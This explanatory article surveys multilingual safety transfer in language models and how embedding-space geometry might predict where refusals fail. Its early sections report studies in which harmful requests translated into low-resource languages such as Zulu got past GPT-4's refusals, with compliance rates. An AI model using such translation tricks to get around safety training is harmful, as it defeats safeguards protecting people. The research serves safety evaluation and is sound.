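# Predicting where safety behaviour fails to transfer between languages from the geometry of embedding spaces

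## Language models, embedding spaces and refusal in different languages

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing in many languages, then train it to follow instructions and to decline those that would help someone do harm, which researchers call refusal. Most of the examples used to teach refusal are in English, and its carryover to other languages, called safety transfer, is uneven. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it fully in Zulu or Bengali.

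A language model represents every word and every request as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Some points lie close together and others far apart, and the arrangement for one language may or may not resemble the arrangement for another. Researchers have compared these arrangements for more than a decade, mostly to find translations of words. Using them to predict where refusals will fail is newer and less settled.

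### Words and texts as vectors

A vector here is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. The word-vector programs of the 2010s gave each word in a vocabulary a vector of a few hundred numbers. They started with random numbers and adjusted them, using large amounts of text, until a word's vector helped predict the words around it. "Doctor" and "nurse" appear near similar words, so they end up with similar vectors. Together, the vectors make up an embedding space, in which distance and direction reflect meaning.

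The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine of u = (2, 1) with (4, 2) is 1, although the second vector is twice as long. The cosine of u with (1, 2) is 0.8, and with (−1, 2) it is 0. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which is useful because the length of a word vector depends partly on how common the word is.

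The cosine between two word vectors is meaningful only if both are in the same space. If one program learns English and another learns Swahili, the axes of their spaces are unrelated, so the cosine between "water" in the first and "maji" in the second is meaningless. The words can still be arranged similarly within each space. For example, the position of "water" relative to "river" and "drink" may be similar to that of "maji" relative to "mto" and "kunywa". The older research on geometry compares these arrangements.

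### One tokenizer and one set of weights

Older word vectors are fixed, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. A language model computes new vectors for each text. It relies on a tokenizer, a program that first splits the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from a sample of text by making frequent strings of characters into single tokens. A common English word is therefore usually one token, while a word in a language that is rare in the sample is split into several. Many tokenizers split text into bytes when the vocabulary hardly covers its script. An Amharic character takes three bytes, so a short word can become a dozen tokens.

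Each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, and in current models it has thousands of entries. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, write h_k(x) for the hidden state at layer k on the last token of a request x. Researchers often use this hidden state because only the last position can draw on the whole request. The model also uses the final layer's hidden state at that position to compute the first word of its reply, and so whether the reply opens with an apology or with instructions.

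A language model processes text in every language with the same tokenizer and the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what each layer does. An English request and its Hausa translation therefore produce hidden states in the same vector space at any given layer, so one can compute the cosine between them directly. The cosine may still be low, because training a model to predict text does not explicitly require translations to have similar hidden states. They become similar where treating them alike helps prediction, and a model has fewer chances to learn this for a language that is rare in its training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), reports that languages with rich word formation and under-represented scripts often have fragmented tokens and weaker representations of meaning,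 which makes refusals less reliable.

### How models learn to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model will continue a request for harmful instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the safety training that usually follows. People judge answers for safety, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and developers adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score well with the reward model. Staff then try to provoke harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and developers patch the failures with filters or more training. None of these steps adds a rule about languages, so the adjusted weights affect a request in Hausa only to the extent that the model already processes it as it does English.

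The two stages of training cover very different ranges of languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that a model gains its multilingual ability in the first stage, and that the later safety stage has not regulated that ability properly. The reasons are largely practical. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model* that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for unpleasant work with harmful examples, and that expert red-teaming rarely reaches smaller languages at scale. Language models could translate harmful examples or write new ones, but they often refuse because of their own safety training. Ordinary machine translation avoids these refusals but loses local content, such as a slur that only one community uses.

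### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language has little text available for training, but studies set the threshold differently. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for most models. They counted a language as high-resource if its share was above 1%, medium-resource if it was between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it was below 0.1%. Aziz and colleagues use the same cut-offs and explain that they rely on a proxy because developers usually do not disclose the mixture of languages they trained on.

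An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts languages into six classes by how many Wikipedia pages they have and how many labelled datasets two large catalogues list for them. The bottom class, with almost no pages or datasets, held 2,191 languages, 88% of those counted, with about a billion speakers, while the top class held seven languages. Yong and colleagues took their tiers from this scheme, so they classify some large languages differently from Deng and colleagues. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium-resource, while Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource.

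A language can lack more than text. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found that they call languages low-resource for reasons ranging from the number of native speakers to missing software tools. The most common criterion was a shortage of labelled data, at 39.8%. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, distinguish a scarcity of data from a scarcity of tests and of institutions that could build them. A language can be short of data or tests without being short of both. Scarce data affects the embedding vectors, while scarce tests are the reason to predict safety failures.

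### The first measurements of the gap

The first systematic figures on refusal in different languages date from 2023 and are now out of date. Yong et al. and Deng et al. both gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 harmful requests translated from English, and Deng et al. also tested ChatGPT. Both measured the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Yong et al. used 520 requests and had people label the replies. Deng et al. used 315 requests, translated by native speakers, and had GPT-4 grade English versions of the replies. GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human raters in an earlier trial.

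| Study and model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, GPT-4, any of four languages | 0.96% | 10.96% | 21.92% | 79.04% |
| Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT, average of three languages | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4, average of three languages | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The averages in the lower two rows are the source of the much-quoted result that unsafe output was about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The 79% figure is a combined rate, because Yong and colleagues counted a request as answered if GPT-4 complied in any one of the four low-resource languages. The rates for single languages ranged from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu. Lemofouet and colleagues compare the combined 79% with single-language rates of under 15% for high-resource languages.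 The matching combined rate for high-resource languages was 11%.

When the results for Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages are combined in the same way, the GPT-4 rate is about 23%, far below 79%. But for Bengali, which both teams tested, the results are nearly the same, at 12.7% and 13.3%. Rates vary widely among low-resource languages, and the choice of languages probably explains much of the gap between the studies, since only the one with the 79% rate included Zulu and Scots Gaelic, where GPT-4 failed most often.

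Harmful replies were not always more common in languages with less text. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's replies were neither refusals nor usable answers. Often the model only named the language or translated the request back into English. A model has to know a language fairly well to give harmful help in it, so the worst failures are likely to be in the middle of the range, in languages that a model knows well enough to answer in but in which it does not reliably refuse.

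The pattern is less regular in newer models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open-weight models in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B answered about 0.5% of the harmful requests or fewer, both in English and in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered 0% in English and an average of 13.7% in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered more in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found a similar split among commercial systems. GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, while Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa. A language's resource tier and a model's record in English are therefore both poor predictors of how that model will behave in the language.

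### Why prediction is wanted

Testing every model in every language would show directly where safety behaviour fails to transfer, but nobody can do this. There are over 7,000 living languages, according to Our World in Data, which draws on the 2026 edition of the catalogue Ethnologue. Of the 27 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items) that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, seven centre on low-resource languages, and Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. Developers' own tests can be narrow too. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, responses to harmful requests differed little across the seven languages tested: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. Academic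 research does not make up for this. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that even well-resourced languages other than English received minimal attention, and that the gap was growing.

Each added language requires people who speak it well and can judge harmful content. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark in 28 languages for which professionals earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour adapting prompts, and a hate-speech dataset for 15 African languages that more than 20 institutions assembled. Using a language model to grade the answers saves limited labour. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that researchers still validate these automatic judges mostly in English, so human checking remains essential in the languages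 where competent checkers are hardest to find.

The existing research is recent and scattered. Lemofouet and colleagues selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and sorted them under training methods, risks, benchmarks and the factors that govern transfer. The causes they identify include uneven language coverage in the first stage of training, a lack of human judgements from native speakers, poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety, and tests that ignore local culture. They do not measure how much each cause contributes. Not all of these causes would show up in a model's vectors. Thin coverage in training should leave traces in the geometry, but a geometric measurement made on translated English requests cannot detect a local harm that those requests never mention.

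Measuring a model's hidden states takes less work than human testing. Anyone who has the model's weights can do it without collecting or grading any answers. Some measurements need only a word list or a set of translated sentences, while others need a modest number of translated harmful and harmless requests. If these measurements predicted in which languages refusals were likely to fail, testers could start with those.

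A correlation between embedding geometry and safety failures would not settle whether geometry can predict where those failures occur. Languages with little training text may well have both distorted embedding spaces and weak refusals, so a geometric measure might only be a proxy for the amount of text, which one can look up without examining the model. Aziz and colleagues also point out that when a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and failed to act on it, and the answer looks the same in both cases. A geometric measure that detects the first kind of failure could miss the second.

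## What near-isomorphic means and how it is measured

Researchers first compared the geometry of languages to translate words. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained English and Spanish word vectors on separate bodies of text, reduced some of them to two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand. The English numbers from one to five formed much the same pattern as the Spanish ones, and so did the names of some animals. The researchers reasoned that the patterns match because all languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is smaller than a dog. If the patterns match across the whole vocabulary, a single map should carry every English word close to its Spanish translation, including words that are in no dictionary.

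### A linear map from a small dictionary

The map is a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another and can rotate or stretch a space. To find it, Mikolov and colleagues took word pairs from a dictionary, with xᵢ as the vector of a source word and zᵢ as the vector of its translation, and minimised

Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

This is the total squared distance between the mapped words and their translations. To translate a new word with vector x, a program computes Wx and picks the word in the other language whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to Wx.

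The dictionary paired the 5,000 most frequent source words with translations from Google Translate, and the next 1,000 words served as the test. The program's first choice was right for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. A method that only compared spellings got 13% and 5% right, so shared spelling explains little of the Czech result. With several billion words of training text, accuracy from English to Spanish rose to 53%, which is an underestimate because correct synonyms counted as mistakes. Low cosines partly predicted errors. When the program skipped every word whose best match had a cosine below 0.6, it translated 54% of the words and got 71% of those right.

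### Graphs, distances and rotations

In mathematics, two structures are isomorphic if a one-to-one correspondence between them preserves the structure exactly. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) point out in *IsoVec* that language researchers use the word more loosely, for spaces that are geometrically similar to some degree.

Graph isomorphism depends only on which words are neighbours. Each graph has a dot for every word and a line from each dot to its nearest neighbour or few nearest neighbours. Two such graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one produces the other.

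Isometry requires every pair of words to be as far apart as their translations. If "water" lies 0.6 from "river" in English, their translations must also lie 0.6 apart. When both spaces have their average at the origin, the isometries between them are exactly the rotations and reflections (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019, *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*).

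Two embedding spaces are near-isomorphic if the best rotation of one onto the other places most words closer to their translations than to any other word. Distances between words may differ a little across the two spaces, as long as the resulting errors are smaller than the gaps between neighbouring words.

Exact graph isomorphism fails even in easy cases. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, compared English and German vectors trained on Wikipedia with identical settings. Because the most frequent words do not correspond one to one ("the" is "der", "die" or "das" in German), they used the most frequent English words and their translations. The neighbour graphs of the top ten words were not isomorphic, and neither were those of the top ten nouns, which word vectors usually represent well. For frequent English nouns and their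 Spanish translations, only one of ten random samples gave isomorphic graphs.

A single changed neighbour breaks graph isomorphism, however small the change in distance behind it. This test therefore can't support the conclusion of Søgaard and colleagues that word embeddings are not even approximately isomorphic across languages. In the same paper, a learned map translated about 82% of test words correctly from English to Spanish. It is therefore more useful to measure how closely two spaces match.

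### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

A map that can stretch the space may fit its dictionary well and still distort the rest of the vocabulary. Later researchers therefore required W to be orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Such a W can only rotate or reflect the space, so it preserves all dot products and therefore every similarity between two words of the same language. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting gain in translation accuracy as significant.

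Let the rows of X be the vectors of the dictionary's source words, and the rows of Y those of their translations. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²  subject to  WᵀW = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Peter Schönemann published a solution in 1966. An orthogonal W does not change any vector's length, so when one expands the square, only the term −2 tr(WᵀXᵀY) depends on W. Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the aim is to make this trace as large as possible. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀWU. Since Z is also orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when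 Z = I. This gives

W = VUᵀ

For example, suppose that "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) in one language, while their translations are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two words is 0.8 in both languages, and a 90-degree rotation maps both words onto their translations. If the cosine in the second language were 0.5, no rotation could match both pairs, and the Procrustes solution would be the rotation with the smallest total squared error.

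How well a rotation fits also depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Zhang and colleagues derive two requirements for a perfect fit: each word's vector must be as long as its translation's, and the average vectors of the two languages must be equally long. Scaling every vector to length 1 meets the first requirement, and shifting the average to zero meets the second. Each step partly undoes the other, so the researchers alternate them until both requirements hold. With the raw vectors, a Procrustes map from English to Japanese translated 1.7% of words correctly. One round of centring and scaling raised this to 12.3%, and five rounds of their procedure raised it to 44.3%. Accuracy for Spanish barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.5%. Much of the apparent mismatch between English and Japanese therefore came from the lengths and averages of the vectors, which were easy to correct.

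### Finding translations as a test

The task that Mikolov and colleagues set, now called bilingual lexicon induction, is the usual test of whether two embedding spaces align. Most studies report precision at 1, the share of test words whose nearest word in the other language is a correct translation. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) instead uses the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit when the correct translation ranks below first. If the correct translations of three words rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

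The choice of the "nearest" word needs some care, because a few words, called hubs, are close to a great many others and come up as false translations. A common correction replaces the cosine with

2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where x is the mapped source vector, y is a candidate translation, and r is a word's average cosine with its nearest neighbours (usually ten) in the other language. A hub has a high r and loses its advantage.

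Translation accuracy depends on the method as well as the spaces. When Søgaard and colleagues mapped English to Finnish with no dictionary, they translated fewer than one word in a thousand correctly. With the same vectors, but with identically spelled words as a makeshift dictionary, they translated 28% correctly. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (Marchisio, Saad-Eldin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar contrast between English and Estonian. With 25 dictionary pairs, Procrustes translated 0.1% of words correctly, while a method that directly matched the two graphs of word similarities translated 47%. Twenty-five pairs are too few to fix a rotation in 300 dimensions, even if a good rotation exists. A failed translation test is therefore weak evidence that two spaces have different shapes, which is one reason to measure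 their shapes directly.

### Comparing neighbours and distances

An isomorphism measure estimates how closely two embedding spaces match, usually without fitting a map. Søgaard and colleagues introduced eigenvector similarity after finding that their neighbour graphs were not isomorphic. For each graph, one forms the Laplacian matrix L = D − A. A has a 1 wherever a line joins two words and a 0 elsewhere, and D has the number of lines at each word on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L, a set of numbers called its spectrum, summarise the shape of the whole graph. The measure is

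Δ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

where λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of the two Laplacians. To choose k, one finds for each graph how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90% of the total, and takes the smaller number. Despite the name, a higher value means less similar graphs.

Suppose that in one language three words form a path, with lines from the middle word to the other two, and that in the other language all three are joined in a triangle. The path has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, and the triangle has 0, 3 and 3. In both graphs it takes the two largest to reach 90%, so k = 2 and

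Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4

The eigenvalues do not depend on which word each node represents. If both languages' graphs are paths of the same length, but "cat" is in the middle of one and the word for "dog" is in the middle of the other, Δ is 0 although the words have different neighbours. Two graphs can even have the same spectrum without being isomorphic under any relabelling. A Δ of 0 therefore does not establish isomorphism, although a positive Δ between complete spectra rules it out. Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) also object in *The Secret is in the Spectra* that the graph discards distances, because the line between two words is the same whether they are very close or only closer than the rest.

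The Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which Patra and colleagues brought to this problem, keeps the distances. It starts from the Hausdorff distance between two sets of points:

H(X, Y) = max{ supₓ infᵧ d(x, y), supᵧ infₓ d(x, y) }

In words, one finds the distance from every point in either set to the nearest point in the other set, and takes the largest of these distances. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest value of H that any isometric transformations f and g of the two spaces can achieve:

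GH(X, Y) = inf_{f,g} H(f(X), g(Y))

It is a worst-case measure, so one badly placed word can determine the result. The nearest point also need not be the word's translation.

Nobody can compute this exactly for thousands of words, so researchers use a substitute, the bottleneck distance. They link all words of one language that lie within a distance t of each other, then slowly raise t, so that words merge into clusters until only one cluster remains. They record the values of t at which clusters merge, do the same for the other language, match the two lists of values as closely as possible, and take the largest remaining difference. The result is only a lower bound on the true distance. For example, three points in a row at 0, 1 and 2 all merge at t = 1, and so do the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The bottleneck distance between the two shapes is therefore 0, even though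 no rotation turns the row into the triangle.

Relational similarity uses a dictionary. One takes a set of translation pairs, computes the cosine between every two words within each language, and correlates the two lists:

RSIM = corr( cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) )

where corr is Pearson's correlation over all pairs i ≠ j. If three words have cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in one language, and their translations have 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is about 0.97. Identical spaces score 1, but a score of 1 does not prove that two spaces are isometric. Cosines of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1 would correlate perfectly with the first list although each is only half as large, and no rotation changes a cosine.

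This measure has two versions. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio and colleagues match each cosine with the cosine of the translated word pair, while Vulić and colleagues sort both lists before correlating them. The two results can differ widely. If the second language had the cosines 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, in that order, the paired version would give −0.70, but the sorted version would still give 0.97, because sorting discards the information about which words are similar.

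### Comparing singular values

Graphs and pairwise distances are slow to compute for large vocabularies, so eigenvector similarity and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance usually cover only a few thousand frequent words. Dubossarsky and colleagues propose measures that can use the whole vocabulary. They apply the singular value decomposition to the full matrix of centred word vectors and compare only the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. These describe how far the cloud of words stretches along each of its main directions. The singular value gap between two languages is

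SVG = Σᵢ (log σᵢ¹ − log σᵢ²)²

where the superscripts stand for the two languages. Take one cloud with singular values of 4, 2 and 1, and another that stretches equally in all directions, with 4, 4 and 4. With natural logarithms, the gap is about 2.40.

Other measures start from each space separately. The condition number, σ₁/σ_d, is the ratio of the longest stretch to the shortest. When it is high, small errors in the vectors can turn into large errors after mapping, and a map learned from a few thousand words may not work for the rest. But the smallest singular values often contain mostly noise. To leave them out, one first estimates how many directions matter, which is the effective rank:

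erank = ⌊e^H⌋, with H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ and pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Here H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the stretch is spread over the directions, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, e^H is about 2.6 for the uneven cloud, so its effective rank is 2, and that of the even cloud is 3. The effective condition number replaces σ_d with the singular value at the effective rank:

κ = σ₁ / σ_erank

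This gives 4/2 = 2 for the uneven cloud and 4/4 = 1 for the even one.

Dubossarsky and colleagues combine two languages' effective condition numbers into one score by taking their harmonic mean, 2κ₁κ₂ / (κ₁ + κ₂), which lies closer to the smaller number. A lower score should mean easier mapping. The two clouds score 1.33 together, but the uneven cloud scores 2 when paired with an exact copy of itself. The score thus indicates how robust a map is likely to be, but it is a poor measure of whether the two spaces are alike, since two noisy spaces score high even if they are identical.

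Most of these measures don't test whether words line up with their translations. Randomly reassigning the Spanish vectors among the Spanish words being compared would break the match between translations, but the shape of the cloud would stay the same, and so would the scores on these measures.

| Measure | Score of two identical spaces | Words compared, in one study | Does shuffling one language's words change it? |
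|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector similarity | 0 | 10 samples of 10 words (Søgaard and colleagues) | No |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | 0 | 5,000 per language (Patra and colleagues) | No |
| Relational similarity | 1 | 1,000 translation pairs (*IsoVec*) | Yes, unless the lists are sorted |
| Singular value gap | 0 | 200,000 per language (Dubossarsky and colleagues) | No |
| Effective condition number, harmonic mean | No fixed value | 200,000 per language (Dubossarsky and colleagues) | No |

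Only paired relational similarity tests whether words that are neighbours in one language have translations that are neighbours in the other. The other measures can still be useful, because words in real embedding spaces are not arranged at random, and spaces with the same overall shape may well have translations in corresponding positions. This is an empirical assumption and does not follow from the formulas.

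### Ranking languages by their scores

Predicting where refusals will fail requires comparing languages, for example to decide whether to test Bengali or Tamil first. But Vulić and colleagues warn in a footnote that the absolute scores of different language pairs are "not directly comparable". They instead tracked the score of one pair, such as English and Spanish, as they trained the Spanish vectors on more text or for longer. They kept the dictionary and the English vectors fixed, so any change in the score had to come from the Spanish vectors.

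Much more varies between language pairs. Relational similarity for Arabic and Japanese was computed on 1,000 random translations from each language's own dictionary, so the two scores are based on different words. A list of the most frequent words has a similar problem, because in a heavily inflected language many of the entries are forms of the same word. How the vectors are prepared also matters. In the same study, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance was much higher when the vectors were left unnormalised, especially for rare words early in training.

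Eigenvector similarity scores depend heavily on the details of how they are measured. The published score for English and Spanish is 2.07 in Søgaard and colleagues' paper, 5.9 in Patra and colleagues' and 9.91 in Marchisio and colleagues' graph-matching study. The order of languages also changes. In Patra and colleagues' results, French (4.1) is closer to English than Russian (14.7) is, whereas in the graph-matching study Russian (14.2) is closer than French (27.9). The number of words used is a likely reason for these differences, since Patra and colleagues tried sets of 100 to 10,000 words and reported the setting that best matched translation accuracy.

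The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is more stable when the vectors are the same, with French at 0.17 and Russian at about 0.45 in both papers. But it also changes with the training text. Ukrainian scored 0.34 with vectors trained on Wikipedia and 1.17 in *IsoVec*, which used vectors trained on a small news collection. The tester's question would get a different answer from each paper, because Tamil is closer to English than Bengali is in the graph-matching study (0.26 against 0.49), while Bengali is slightly closer in *IsoVec* (0.34 against 0.39).

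Different measures also produce different language rankings from the same vectors. Across 16 languages, Marchisio and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.43 between eigenvector similarity and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Macedonian was second closest to English by the Gromov–Hausdorff distance but eleventh by eigenvector similarity, while Estonian was last and sixth, respectively.

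Despite this warning, some comparisons between languages are still useful. Patra and colleagues and Dubossarsky and colleagues both find that scores across language pairs are related to how well the languages perform in other tasks. Large differences in score are probably informative, but small ones may not be, even within one language pair. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio and colleagues trained many slightly different spaces for each language, and those with higher relational similarity to English did not produce better translations.

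A fair ranking of languages would need the same word list in every language, similar amounts of text on similar subjects, and the same training and normalisation. Repeating the ranking with other word samples and at least one other measure would show which differences persist. Even then, grouping languages would be safer than ranking them strictly. Comparing English with itself would also help to interpret the scores. When Vulić and colleagues trained English vectors on samples of Wikipedia and aligned them with vectors trained on all of it, frequent words matched perfectly only once the sample reached a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. With less text than that, a poor score does not show that a language differs from English.

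## Why embedding spaces diverge: data, language distance, script and subject matter

Embedding spaces match closely for some pairs of languages and poorly for others, and researchers have disagreed about why. If the main cause were a difference in grammar or a shortage of text, a table of language families or corpus sizes would predict where safety behaviour fails to transfer nearly as well as a geometric measurement. The dispute began with word vectors and has since moved to language models. Word vectors take so little compute that researchers can train them many times under controlled conditions.

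### A method that worked for Spanish and failed for Finnish

A popular mapping method from 2018 needs no dictionary. One program adjusts a matrix W that maps source words into the target space, while a second program, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the mapped words from real target words. W is adjusted until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Pairs of frequent words that are each other's closest match then serve as a dictionary for the Procrustes solution. Because the method starts without any translations, it depends entirely on the two languages' embedding spaces having nearly the same shape.

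The mapping method's inventors had tested it mainly on Spanish, French, German, Russian and Chinese. Søgaard and colleagues added languages with other kinds of grammar, including Finnish and Estonian, which attach strings of endings to a word and have more than ten cases. The method correctly translated 81.9% of English test words into Spanish, 46.8% into Polish, 45.1% into Hungarian and 32.7% into Turkish. For Finnish, Greek and Estonian, the figure was below 0.1%.

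The Finnish vectors came from 12 million words and the Spanish ones from 363 million. To test whether this lack of text explained the poor Finnish result, Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, about as much text as they had for English, and precision was still 0.0%. Estonian and Finnish, which are close relatives, mapped onto each other with a precision of 29.6%. The researchers concluded that the language pair matters in its own right, along with the subject matter of the text and the algorithm that produces the vectors.

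The Finnish test does not isolate the effect of corpus size, because the subject matter changed too. The larger corpus consisted of web pages, while the English vectors apparently still came from Wikipedia. The grammatical explanation is also uncertain. Hungarian has as many cases as Finnish but mapped fairly well, while the mapping for Greek, which has only three, failed. Søgaard and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on where a language marks grammatical relations, but seven languages are too few to establish this.

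Two of their other results suggest that the search for a map often failed even where a usable map existed. Across runs with different random starting numbers, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did roughly as well as Turkish about one time in ten. Cutting the vectors from 300 entries to 40 raised precision to 13.5% for Estonian, 15.3% for Finnish and 24.2% for Greek, but lowered it to 50.3% for Spanish.

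The training algorithm had as large an effect as the language. Word vectors can come from predicting the surrounding words from a given word (skip-gram) or a word from its surroundings (CBOW). With skip-gram vectors for English and CBOW vectors for Spanish, precision fell from 81.9% to zero. The CBOW vectors still matched human judgements of which Spanish words are similar, so two spaces can each represent meaning well and still be hard to match. This cause does not apply within a single language model, which processes all languages with the same weights.

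### Cutting Spanish down to the size of Quechua

Two years later the same three researchers, Vulić and colleagues, revised their explanation. They noted that the languages considered distant from English often also have little text, so earlier comparisons had mixed the effects of language distance and data size. Researchers could not enlarge the Quechua Wikipedia, but they could separate the two effects by using less Spanish text.

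Researchers trained word vectors on samples of 10,000 to 15 million sentences from the Spanish, Arabic and Japanese Wikipedias, then mapped them to vectors from the full English Wikipedia. Accuracy and isomorphism scores rose with the amount of text in all three languages. For frequent Spanish words, accuracy levelled off at one to two million sentences, while rarer words needed about ten million. Longer training on the same text also helped, with no clear sign of levelling off. Even vectors trained on English samples needed a million sentences to match the full English vectors perfectly on frequent words. The Armenian, Uzbek and Latvian Wikipedias have about a million sentences each, and the Amharic, Yoruba and Khmer Wikipedias have about a twentieth as many.

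The researchers then compared Spanish with Basque, Quechua and Galician, whose speakers live in some of the same regions. First they took random samples of equal size for each pair. Next they kept only articles that existed in both languages and sampled similar amounts from each, so the topics matched. Finally they lemmatised the text, replacing each word with its dictionary form, which removes most endings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for mapping from English, with Spanish before the slash.

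| Training text | Spanish / Basque | Spanish / Quechua | Spanish / Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 / 0.466 | 0.572 / 0.066 | 0.757 / 0.689 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 / 0.411 | 0.037 / 0.054 | 0.680 / 0.663 |
| Equal size, matched topics | 0.663 / 0.420 | 0.081 / 0.060 | 0.669 / 0.671 |
| Matched topics, lemmatised | 0.533 / 0.404 | 0.052 / 0.041 | 0.619 / 0.596 |

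With only 409,000 words of topic-matched text, Spanish aligned with English about as badly as Quechua did. (Spanish's score on the full Wikipedia is lower here than in the other columns because the researchers used a smaller and poorer dictionary to match Quechua's.) So too little text can ruin the match even for a language that otherwise aligns very well. But both scores are close to zero, so the comparison can't show whether Quechua would align as well as Spanish if it had 300 million words.

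Basque had enough text for a more informative comparison. Its gap to Spanish shrank from 0.291 to 0.129, but equalising sample sizes accounted for only 0.040 of that reduction and matching topics for 0.008. Lemmatisation accounted for the remaining 0.114, almost entirely because the Spanish score got worse; the Basque score barely changed. Removing word endings may have discarded information that helped Spanish. On this evidence, the amount of text explains the Quechua result well but the Basque result poorly.

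The same procedure applied to South Asian languages reduced the gap between Bengali and Tamil from 0.101 to 0.031. Bengali and Urdu, which are related, scored almost the same from the start. All these scores were low, at about 0.25 or less, so the small gaps again partly reflect how badly all three languages aligned.

### How the mapping method affects the answer

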